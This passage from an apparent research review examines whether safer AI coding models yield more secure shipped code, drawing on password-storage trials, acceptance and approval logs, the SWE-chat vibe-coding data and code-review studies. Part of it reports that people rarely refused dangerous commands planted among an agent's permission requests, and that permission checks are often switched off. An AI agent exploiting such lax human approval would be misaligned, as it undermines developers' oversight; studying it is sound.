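Researchers can also learn from cases where outside events force developers to change models. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects, but access to it raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −1.4 to +4.3).

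That result does not show whether Fable 5's code was more secure, or even better. The merge rate was already above 90% before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied.

The same method could measure security if researchers inspected the code merged before, during and after the suspension. They would be studying developers working on their own projects with their normal prompts and tools. They would also need to score both models on security separately, since the model that does better on SWE-Bench Pro may not write safer code. The data Hua released replace repository names with identifiers, so researchers would first have to collect the pull requests again.

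## Experiments that instruct or warn the developer

Researchers can also keep the assistant the same and change what they tell the developer. This matters because models often write safer code when someone asks for it, but few developers ask.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, tested the effect of the instruction "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." They observed 21 computer science students in a laboratory in 2023, then ran a randomised trial with 80 freelance developers in 2024. All participants had to finish the Java registration code for a university social network.

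### How to store a password

A website should store a *hash* of each user's password, a string that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. At login, the site hashes what the visitor typed and compares the result with the stored hash. If the site stored the passwords themselves, anyone who stole the database could log in as any user.

If a site only hashes passwords, two users with the same password get the same hash, so an attacker can look up common passwords in a table prepared in advance. To prevent this, the site can combine each password with a *salt*, a random value that is different for each user, before hashing it. Good methods also repeat the hashing many times, which slows down an attacker who is guessing passwords.

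Yardim and colleagues scored each solution from 0 to 7, with one point each for hashing, salting, a long enough hash, enough repetitions of the hash, a random salt, a long enough salt and a hash function that needs a lot of memory. A program that used bcrypt, a common function for hashing passwords, typically earned six points, which the researchers treat as the industry standard. One unsalted round of SHA-256, a fast general-purpose hash, earned two. Storing passwords in plaintext, which anyone with the database can read, earned none.

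### The effect of one sentence

The researchers randomly assigned 20 freelancers to each of four sets of instructions.

| Extra instruction | Used AI | First submitted plaintext | First submission met industry standard | Mean first score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
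| Store the password securely | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

On first submissions, each group told to store passwords securely scored significantly higher than each group not told to. The weakest of these four differences was between the group told both to store passwords securely and to use AI and the group told neither (p = 0.048 after correction for multiple comparisons). Telling developers to use AI made no significant difference, whether or not they were also told to store passwords securely.

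Of the 40 developers who received the security instruction, 21 still fell short of the industry standard at first. Afterwards, 31 of the 40 said they would have stored the passwords securely without the instruction. Developers were assigned to groups at random, so the 40 who did not receive it are a fair check on that belief, and only six of them hashed the passwords in their first submission.

*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) describes studies from before AI assistants in which students and freelancers also did not think they needed to store passwords securely unless someone told them so.

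Yardim and colleagues asked 41 of the 80 developers for a secure version after they submitted code that stored passwords in plaintext. Of the 35 who sent new code, 33 hashed the passwords and 19 met the industry standard. The six who refused had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Several of them thought the passwords were already encrypted.

After this second request, the developers who had received no extra instruction at the start averaged 5.2, compared with 4.6 for those who had the security instruction from the beginning. Asking for security once the code works may therefore be at least as effective as asking in advance. But the comparison favours the late request, because nobody asked developers who had chosen a weak hash to try again.

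The instruction to store the password securely probably worked well partly because it named what to protect. A developer can search for that phrase or paste it into ChatGPT. Mousavi and colleagues told their developers only that security would count, and every program still contained a mistake. Someone told only that security matters has no hint that a connection needs a hostname check.

### Developers who chose to use AI

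The trial assigned the instructions at random, but developers chose whether to use AI. Yardim and colleagues found that AI users did much better than non-users in the group given both instructions. Based on the individual scores, the 13 users averaged 4.6 on their first submission and the seven non-users averaged 0.9.

Those seven had all ignored an instruction to use AI, and six of them also submitted code that stored passwords in plaintext, despite an instruction to store them securely. They may have read the task less carefully than the others or known less about security. Among developers who were told to store passwords securely but were given no instruction about AI, AI users averaged 4.2 and non-users 3.7.

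Comparing the scores of AI users and non-users can be misleading. AI users had a higher average final score than non-users in all four groups, but the group told to use AI, where 15 people did, scored well below the group given no extra instruction, where only seven did. If AI itself had raised the scores, the opposite result would be more likely. A rank test on the individual scores gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between these two groups. This would not be significant after the correction that the study applied to its main results, so it is weak evidence that telling people to use AI lowers their scores.

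The trial can't establish Yardim and colleagues' further conclusion that the AI instruction did not weaken the security instruction. Their averages and standard deviations imply that adding the AI instruction could have lowered the score by as much as 2.4 points or raised it by as much as 1.0. The AI instruction also barely changed how many people used AI (13 instead of 11), so comparing these two groups hardly tests the effect of using AI.

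AI also does not explain most of the improvement since an earlier version of the experiment, run before ChatGPT. In that version, freelancers told to store passwords securely averaged 1.8 on their first submission, while in the new trial even those who did not use AI averaged 3.7. The two experiments recruited from different freelance platforms, and developers may also have learned more about password storage in the meantime.

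### What the students did with good advice

The laboratory scores provide little evidence about the effect of instructions, because none of the five students without an extra instruction managed to store any user data. The screen recordings are more useful, since they show what happened to the assistant's advice.

One student, told only to use AI, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. The reply recommended bcrypt in the middle of several suggestions for making the feature work. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt, and later said they would have stored the password securely if an employer had assigned the task.

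Another student had both instructions and received a good bcrypt example, but couldn't install the library it needed. The student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked again how to hash a password. ChatGPT offered SHA-256 without a salt, and the student submitted it and scored two. A third student pasted in a salted bcrypt solution and scored six without knowing what salting was.

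*Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) asked ChatGPT five times how to store a password securely, and four of the answers used bcrypt, a good method. Whether students used a secure method in their programs depended on what they asked ChatGPT, whether the secure version was easy to install and whether it came as code they could paste.

Of the 21 students, 14 said they did not trust AI's suggestions about security, and 11 stressed the need to check its answers. But only two checked each piece of code before using it.

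### Warnings about insecure suggestions

A warning can reach developers after the assistant has given bad advice. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelancers a password storage task under four conditions. In three, the developers worked with a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had altered to suggest MD5, an old hash that attackers can compute far too quickly. The researchers tested security prompts, warnings about the insecure suggestions, and published guidelines on password storage.

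These measures made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those notified about the insecure suggestion still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly believing it was secure. In the formula for what ships, that corresponds to a catch rate of about 0.68 for this one flaw. The figure alone does not show how much the warnings helped, because some developers would have rejected MD5 without a warning. Bappy and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, say that security prompts and guidelines reduce the use of insecure code.

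Some developers may have accepted the code because they thought the warning was wrong. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), a study of students that predates AI assistants, quotes one who said "MD5 with complicated salt is pretty secure." Another saw no reason to hash passwords because the connection would already be encrypted. A warning that explains the attack and names a replacement might persuade such people better than one that only calls the code insecure.

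The conditions also favoured the warnings. The altered assistant's suggestion was insecure, so a warning about it, unlike many scanner warnings, was never a false alarm.

### Why security moves from writing to review

Developers who know about a risk often don't think about it until the code is finished. Bappy and colleagues' interviews and coding sessions help explain why. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first prompts to Gemini, although one passage of the paper gives the figure as 12 of the 14 who completed a coding session. The interviews had just covered security, so the engineers might think of it even less in ordinary work.

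Only two of the 14 engineers caught a security problem that the task did not mention. One was building a feature for updating user profiles and saw that Gemini's code took the user's ID from the request, so anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending a different ID. The other finished a repair and then asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Gemini's reply covered attacks that overload a server with traffic, which the engineer had not considered.

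Bappy and colleagues trace the pattern to how people work with these tools. An engineer writing code by hand can think about misuse while deciding how each part should work, whereas one using an assistant first describes the feature and looks for security problems when the code comes back. By then the code may already appear to work, and checking it takes time away from the next task. One engineer admitted to becoming "lazy" with AI tools and no longer reading the code line by line.

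Software professionals in older interviews also said they relied on review. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. The professionals generally distrusted AI-generated code but still used AI for security-critical work. They said they checked the AI's suggestions much as they would check a person's code.

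Klemmer and colleagues caution that people may overstate how much they check, and the students' behaviour gives some support to this. Some of the professionals also considered the risk small because they generated only short pieces of code. That reasoning applies less to coding agents, which can write a whole feature at once.

If developers leave security to review, more depends on the catch rate, which is probably low for missing protections.

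### Does experience help?

Bappy and colleagues found no reliable difference in behavior between engineers who had learned their trade before AI assistants and those who had always used them, though they had expected one. The engineer who spotted the profile flaw had two years' experience or less, and more experienced engineers missed problems of this kind.

This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. Only two people caught anything, so almost any pattern could be due to chance, and nobody in the study had more than five years' experience. The groups also weren't clearly separated by experience, since three of the six engineers classed as starting before 2022 had three years' experience or less when the study took place in late 2025 and early 2026. Jost and colleagues' larger experiment did find a link between programming experience and security.

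Bappy and colleagues suggest that specific knowledge and habits matter more than years of experience. One successful engineer recognised a particular flaw, and the other habitually asked a follow-up question, which is an easy habit to copy. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on two people.

### Who should make the request?

Companies could train developers to ask for security, build the request into the tool, or choose a model that writes secure code without being asked. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes vulnerable code for 40% of plain requests and 20% of requests that mention security. If one request in ten mentions security, 38% of the code is vulnerable. Training developers to mention it in half their requests would lower that to 30%, and a tool that adds the instruction to every request would lower it to 20%. To do better than a new model that writes vulnerable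 code for 25% of plain requests, training would have to get developers to mention security in more than three quarters of their requests.

The evidence for training is mostly indirect. Yardim and colleagues showed that a specific request works when someone else supplies it with the task, but they did not test whether developers learn to make such requests themselves. The engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study could explain vulnerabilities but still did not mention them in their prompts, which suggests that teaching people about flaws is not enough. Training might work better if it taught one fixed habit, such as asking for a security check whenever a feature starts working.

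If a tool includes the instruction automatically, no one has to remember to add it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes sample text for this purpose, which tells assistants to keep passwords and keys out of the code, use standard libraries for handling passwords and choose safe defaults such as encrypted connections (OpenSSF, 2025). Balter, in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, argues that such instructions can greatly improve the chance of getting secure code, but the guide offers expert advice rather than experimental evidence.

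The best evidence for this remedy comes from tests without developers. In one, Andročec's security paragraph cut scanner findings by about a third. Andročec recommends fitting the request to the application, naming the libraries to use and auditing whatever the tool installs. A company can't easily fit one instruction to all its projects, so agents may add login features that some projects don't need. Developers can also override the instruction, as the student who could not install bcrypt did.

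A tool could also ask for a security check after the code works. This is promising because the freelancers improved after the second request, and Sun and colleagues' models could find flaws in their own finished code. However, the freelancers were responding to a person who had seen that they stored passwords in plaintext. An automatic check would first have to detect the problem, and someone would still have to accept the repair.

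A model that is secure by default would help developers who don't think to ask for security, such as the 32 of 40 freelancers who submitted plaintext when nobody had mentioned it. Some models have improved in this way on benchmarks with plain prompts. A developer can also benefit without understanding the protection, as the student who pasted in a salted hash did. It is still unknown how much of a safer model's advantage remains in developers' code.

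Secure defaults also have to work in the developer's project. Suggesting bcrypt does little good if the developer can't install it and settles for a less secure answer.

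## Logs of what developers accept and keep

Logs record what developers do in their own projects, rather than on a task set for an experiment. They often yield an acceptance rate, but "accepting" can mean at least four things: taking a suggestion that appears while typing, keeping the code after editing it, approving an action that an agent wants to carry out, or merging a finished change into the project.

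### One session, four acceptance rates

Suppose a developer adds a login page to an application. A completion tool makes 20 suggestions for the form, and the developer accepts six. Those six contain 30 lines, and 18 remain when the developer commits the code (saves it to the project's history). An agent then writes the server code, and the developer approves 39 of the 40 commands it requests to run. Finally, a colleague merges the pull request.

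| What the log counts | Invented count | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions taken | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Lines from those suggestions still there at the commit | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Agent's commands approved | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Pull requests merged | 1 of 1 | 100% |

If the 20 suggestions contained 100 lines in total, the developer also kept only 18% of those lines. None of these figures shows whether the login page limits wrong password guesses.

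Companies also publish figures that can be mistaken for acceptance rates. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and industry claims, includes a statement by Google's chief executive that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. This figure is AI's share of the code that engineers accepted, and doesn't show how much AI code they rejected. If a model wrote 1,000 lines, and engineers kept 300 and wrote another 100 themselves, AI would have produced 75% of the new code even though engineers had rejected 70% of its output. The same review reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code. Calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of pull requests that engineers turned down.

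### Suggestions and the time spent checking them

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which early users of GitHub Copilot rejected about 70% of the suggestions they saw.

Developers often reconsider suggestions they have accepted. *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development* (Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 29 developers and observations of ten. Developers often changed their minds about whether to trust a suggestion, and they kept only 52% of the original suggestions. They mostly judged suggestions by whether they could understand them and whether the code seemed correct, and a login function that never locks an account after repeated failed attempts can easily meet both criteria.

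METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured acceptance among more experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether each task allowed AI. When it did, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 13 developers with available Cursor data accepted less than 44% of what it generated, probably measured in lines of code, since that is what the researchers collected from Cursor.

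Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all of them said they had to modify it. Screen recordings of 44 tasks show that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. The recordings are better evidence than developers' own accounts, because these same developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had made their tasks take 19% longer.

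Developers who reject code carefully may still not be checking it for security. When the developers explained what they had to fix, they mentioned code style, needless complexity and edits in the wrong place. A low acceptance rate among such developers may reflect high standards for maintainable code, and is little evidence of how many vulnerabilities they caught.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 that covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI.

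The second trial reported time rather than acceptance, but a trial of whether AI makes everyday code less secure would have the same recruitment problem. A trial that randomly assigned participants an older or a newer model might be easier to run, because they would all still have AI.

### Approving an agent's actions

Before an agent runs a command, it may ask the developer for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

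The 97% covers only the actions that Claude Code still asks permission for. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and about half of command-line users have written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. In another Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and more experienced users did so more often. The log may therefore contain the fewest approvals from the people who rely on the agent most.

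Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate could be sensible. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Still, the experiment shows that a 97% approval rate can reveal little about whether people read what they approve.

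The 13.6% does not measure how often developers catch vulnerable code, because a developer who approves a command to run tests has not yet approved the code being tested and may read it carefully afterward. Later approval rates will be hard to compare with the 97%, because in August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

### Following an agent's code into the commit

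*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a much fuller record of how people use coding agents. The dataset first came out in April 2026, and by September it covered almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories. The sessions come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves their conversations with an agent and links them to the resulting commits. About 69% of the sessions use Claude Code.

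Entire estimates how many lines of each commit the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues used this to sort sessions into three groups:

- In *human-only* sessions (25.0%), the agent wrote none of the committed code, though it may have explained code, helped find bugs or handled version control.
- In *collaborative* sessions (33.9%), the agent wrote some of the code but less than 99%.
- In *vibe coding* sessions (41.1%), the agent wrote at least 99%.

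This definition of vibe coding depends on who wrote the code, so a developer who checks every line and asks the agent to make each correction would still count as a vibe coder. Some users do seem to work this way, since even in the vibe coding sessions the most common type of user gave precise technical corrections.

Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the agents' work people kept by replaying the agents' edits in order and comparing the result with the committed files. Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit, with 65.0% in vibe coding sessions and 55.9% in collaborative ones. Most of the rest were deleted by people rather than rewritten by the agent. Baumann and colleagues point out that vibe coders may have kept more because the agent's code suited them better or because they looked at it less closely.

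The overall share was only 44.3% in the April release. The number of repositories more than tripled between the two releases, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the rise may not be due to better models. Both overall shares are probably too high, because a session never enters the dataset if the developer abandons all of the agent's work and commits none of it.

In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and responded with an objection (a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work) in 45.7%. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. The 45.7% is approximate because a language model classified the responses, and it agreed with human labels on whether a response was an objection in 79% of test cases.

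Objections were about equally common in all three groups, so vibe coders were not accepting everything. But an objection can be about anything, and one user kept telling the agent that it was changing the wrong animation setting. Work on user interfaces had one of the highest objection rates of any topic, 74%, perhaps because users can notice a page that looks wrong more easily than a missing hostname check.

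### Do vibe-coded commits contain more flaws?

Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on each project before and after every commit. They counted only findings in files the commit had changed, treating a finding as introduced if it appeared only after the commit and as fixed if it appeared only before.

| Type of commit | Findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
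|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Collaborative | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Vibe coding | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| All | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced findings at about 3.8 times the human-only rate and 3.2 times the collaborative rate. They had one finding in roughly 2,100 lines, compared with one in 8,300 for human-only commits.

This gap is hard to interpret because the rates depend on how many lines were added. The rate for all commits, 0.13, is barely above the human-only rate. If it pools every added line, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the lines, even allowing for rounding, although vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. Judging by the rates for fixed findings, most lines probably came from human-only commits. Some of those commits may have been very large because they included files that nobody typed, such as test data, copied libraries or automatically generated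 lists of packages. Semgrep would find little to flag in many such files, so including them would lower the human-only rate even if the code people wrote was no safer.

Counting flaws per line can also make AI look better than it is. In METR's first trial, developers added 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI. If the number of flaws per task had stayed the same, the number per line would have fallen by about a third.

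The findings also vary in importance. A third of the findings introduced came from one rule about automated build files. Such a file can refer to someone else's tool by a version label, and the tool's owner, or an attacker who takes over the owner's account, could later attach that label to different code. This is a real risk, but not a flaw in the application's own code. The one-third figure is also weak evidence about vibe coding, because vibe-coded commits can account for at most about a fifth of all findings.

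Differences in the kind of code being written could explain the whole gap. For example, code that handles visitors' requests might have one finding per 1,000 lines and all other code 0.05, no matter who writes it. If 44% of vibe-coded lines and 7% of human-only lines handled requests, the overall rates would be 0.47 and 0.12, as in the table. Vibe coders may well build more new web applications, while people who write their own code may spend more time on documentation, settings or small changes to established projects.

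The users may differ too. Someone who lets an agent write everything may know less about security, or may be building a prototype that will never hold anyone's data. Baumann and colleagues adjusted their comparison of costs for the type of request and project, but their vulnerability figures are unadjusted rates.

The result is still plausible, because an agent's code may contain more flaws and people who write none of the code may catch fewer of them. But the 3.8 figure comes from comparing different kinds of commits, so giving the same task to an agent would not necessarily multiply the flaws by 3.8. Comparing similar commits by the same developer in the same project would give a better estimate.

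SWE-chat could also help researchers test whether safer models lead to safer commits. The published analysis compares ways of working, not models, but the logs cover the same kinds of work with different models over several months. Researchers could compare the commits a developer made before and after switching to a newer model. They can also use the prompts to make benchmarks more realistic. Baumann and colleagues describe SecureForge, a project that turned some of the sessions into Python tasks and found that adding security wording to the prompt still helped with requests from real developers.

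### Why a higher acceptance rate can mean two opposite things

A developer may accept more code because the model has improved or because they have stopped checking its suggestions. In a hypothetical example, a developer at first accepts half of the vulnerable suggestions and 90% of the safe ones.

| Invented case | Vulnerable suggestions, of 100 | Vulnerable ones accepted | Safe ones accepted | Acceptance rate |
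|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 54 | 74% |
| Safer model, same checking | 20 | 10 | 72 | 82% |
| Same model, less checking | 40 | 28 | 54 | 82% |

The acceptance rate rises to 82% in both later cases. The number of vulnerable suggestions accepted falls from 20 to 10 with the safer model, but rises to 28 with less checking.

The acceptance rate also depends on factors that have little to do with security or overtrust. *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, a study at Google, found that developers accepted more suggestions when they were familiar with AI suggestions or expert in the programming language, and fewer when the suggestions were long. In Siddeeq and colleagues' tests, asking for security roughly doubled the length of Claude Sonnet 5's programs. Developers might turn down some of that longer code even if it were better, so a safer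 model could have a lower acceptance rate.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) says that acceptance can be a useful proxy for trust when researchers compare ways of presenting suggestions, but warns that people's knowledge, confidence and how hard the task seems also affect whether they take advice. Even when acceptance measures trust, it can't show whether that trust is deserved.

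### What a log would need to record

A log can distinguish a safer model from a less careful developer only if it keeps all the code the model offered, including what the developer rejected. Researchers could then run the same security tests on the offered code and the committed code. The results for the offered code would give w, and comparing the two sets of results would show which flaws the developer removed, missed or added. In the invented example, the acceptance rates are identical, but the developer's catch rate is 0.50 with the safer model and 0.30 with less checking.

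The tests would need to include attacks on the running program, to catch flaws such as a missing login lockout. The log would also need to record the model version, the prompt and the kind of task, so that researchers don't mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the model.

A low catch rate doesn't prove overtrust, since the developer may have read the code and not recognised the flaw. Records of whether developers opened the changed files, how long they spent on them and whether they ran tests would help show whether they overtrusted the code. SWE-chat contains the agent's edits, the conversations and the commits, but it does not measure how long people spent reading.

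The log must also include cases where the model was wrong. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) measured how often developers agreed with an AI's advice about code, but all the advice was correct, so the study could not show whether they would have noticed a mistake. As models improve, ordinary logs will contain fewer mistakes to learn from. A company could plant known flaws in a few suggestions, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, as long as it removed any flaws the developers missed before it released the code.

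## Studies of reviewing AI-written changes

After a developer accepts a model's code, a colleague may review it before release. The most useful experiment would be to plant vulnerabilities in AI-written pull requests and count the ones reviewers catch. The closest experiments used ordinary bugs instead. Surveys and project records provide evidence of how much people check, but not of how many vulnerabilities they find.

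### Telling people that AI wrote the code

Reviewers might check code more carefully if they know that a model wrote it. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen et al., 2024) tested this with 28 people, 24 of them students, who had to find and repair bugs in three small Java projects. GitHub Copilot had written the buggy code from prompts that the researchers designed to make it fail. Half of the participants knew that Copilot had written the code, and the other half were told nothing about its origin. On average, the informed group fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.04).

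The informed group also rated their effort higher, and eye tracking showed that they spent 254 seconds per task looking closely at the text, compared with 207 seconds for the uninformed group. Of the 14 people in the uninformed group, 11 never realised that a model had written the code.

Even the informed group left more than 40% of the bugs in place, although its only task was to find them. All 12 bugs were functional mistakes, such as a constructor that gave a lion feathers, so the result may not apply to vulnerabilities. The paper's sample logs date from autumn 2022, so the code came from an early version of Copilot.

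*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 385 people reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. The researchers varied the revision's correctness, its label (human or AI), and the complexity of the code. The label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, but people accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. This experiment also scored correctness rather than security, so neither experiment measures how often reviewers catch vulnerabilities.

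The different tasks may explain the different results. Tang and colleagues' participants had 20 minutes per task, so they could search more if they were more suspicious. A reviewer can accept a suggested revision with one click, which leaves less opportunity for a label to change what they do. The results could also differ by chance, since Tang and colleagues had only 14 people in each group.

Security instructions can make programs longer and more complex. If a model's safeguards add complexity, reviewers may accept more of the mistakes that remain, and a benchmark that tests only the code would not detect this.

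Comments can make code easier to understand without making it correct. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment with 173 programmers in which AI-written comments affected how closely people's own solutions followed AI-generated code, whatever their expertise.

### What reviewers say they require

Most reviewers say they hold AI-written changes to a higher standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI-written ones, 24.3% the same and 10.9% higher.

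| Respondents' answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval when they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve in that situation and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
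| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

The respondents did not report using more kinds of checks on AI-written code than on human-written code. For difficult logic, they selected an average of 2.9 methods for AI-written changes and 3.0 for human-written ones. They reported asking for clarification less often and running or rewriting code more often when the changes were AI-written.

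If reviewers really behave this way, they would catch a larger share of the flaws in a model's changes than in people's, which would make up for some of the model's extra flaws. But of the 158 respondents who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, only 15 mentioned security, safety or compliance, while 64 mentioned missing knowledge of the project.

People's accounts of their own standards can also be wrong, as Yardim and colleagues found with freelancers and password storage.

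*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports what the same 239 practitioners said about who does the extra work. It uses the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and ownership that a contributor leaves out and the reviewer then has to supply. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes outright, but they were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, it came with evidence beyond passing automated checks, and a person would answer questions about it and maintain the code.

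*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News. The posts describe a team with six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day, and a pull request in which AI-written code skipped most of the user permission checks. The study found the posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so complaints are bound to be overrepresented.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

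Project records show less sign of extra scrutiny. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that open-source projects merged 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Reviews took about as long for both, and projects merged most pull requests of either kind without revision. The lower acceptance rate for agents is weak evidence of stricter review, because most rejections had little to do with flaws in the code. In some cases, for example, another developer had already made the change.

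Other studies conflict on whether projects accept pull requests from agents more or less often than those from people. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), some find lower acceptance for agents, while others find higher acceptance for Claude and Codex. Many of these studies use the same dataset but select different agents and projects, so a difference in acceptance is weak evidence of how carefully people review.

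*Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. When there was a review, automated agents did a substantial part of it, and people often directed the agent instead of inspecting the code independently. Skipped reviews lower the share of vulnerable changes that reviewers catch. If reviewers look at only 40% of vulnerable changes and catch half of those, they catch 20% overall.

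When people do comment on agents' code, they seem to put in slightly more work. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a particular block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They could have been checking more closely, or the code could have needed more explanation and correction.

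These conversations can't show how often people skip review, because the data excludes changes without comments. Zhong and colleagues also classified changes as human-written or AI-written by the account that opened the pull request. If a developer had an agent write a change and submitted it from their own account, it would count as human-written, which could hide part of any difference between the two groups.

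The survey and the project records may both be accurate. Rahman and colleagues surveyed people with code review experience, whose answers describe how they review changes but don't show how many changes reach a reviewer with that experience.

### What developers check when an agent writes the code

The developer who directs an agent is often the first person who can review its work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

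These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many put effort into the plan instead, by discussing the design with the agent and splitting the job into small pieces that they could test separately. Afterwards they looked at several kinds of evidence:

- **The plan.** Some treated a good plan as a sign of good code and did not follow the steps in between.
- **Test results.** Several developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because reading results is much quicker than reading code.
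- **Selected files and summaries.** They opened the files that seemed most important, glanced at the names of functions or read the agent's own account of its changes.
- **The running program.** Some tried out the features by hand.

Each of these checks can fail to reveal that a protection is missing. For example, a plan for a login page may omit a lockout, and neither the tests nor a quick trial of the page will show this unless someone thinks to try many wrong passwords.

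The developers varied in how closely they reviewed AI-written changes. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer's knowledge of the code. Others reviewed changes to established products closely but let agents work freely on prototypes. A prototype could become a problem if a team later turned it into a product without going back to review the code.

Developers trusted agents more in unfamiliar areas. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the two agents agreed. Agreement can be misleading when models share a weakness, as in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where none of six models limited which files a function could open.

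When an agent fixes one problem, it may also change other parts of the code, so some developers felt they had to review everything again. Asking for a missing security check might therefore lead to a second full review, which is a reason to prefer a model that includes the check the first time.

### How volume and plausible code lower the catch rate

Lijo's search curve, in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking, can show how volume and effort combine. Suppose a reviewer has T minutes a day for n changes and divides the time evenly. If finding a flaw takes an average of κ minutes, the catch rate is:

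**c = 1 − e^(−T/(nκ))**

The table uses invented numbers for a reviewer with 120 minutes a day.

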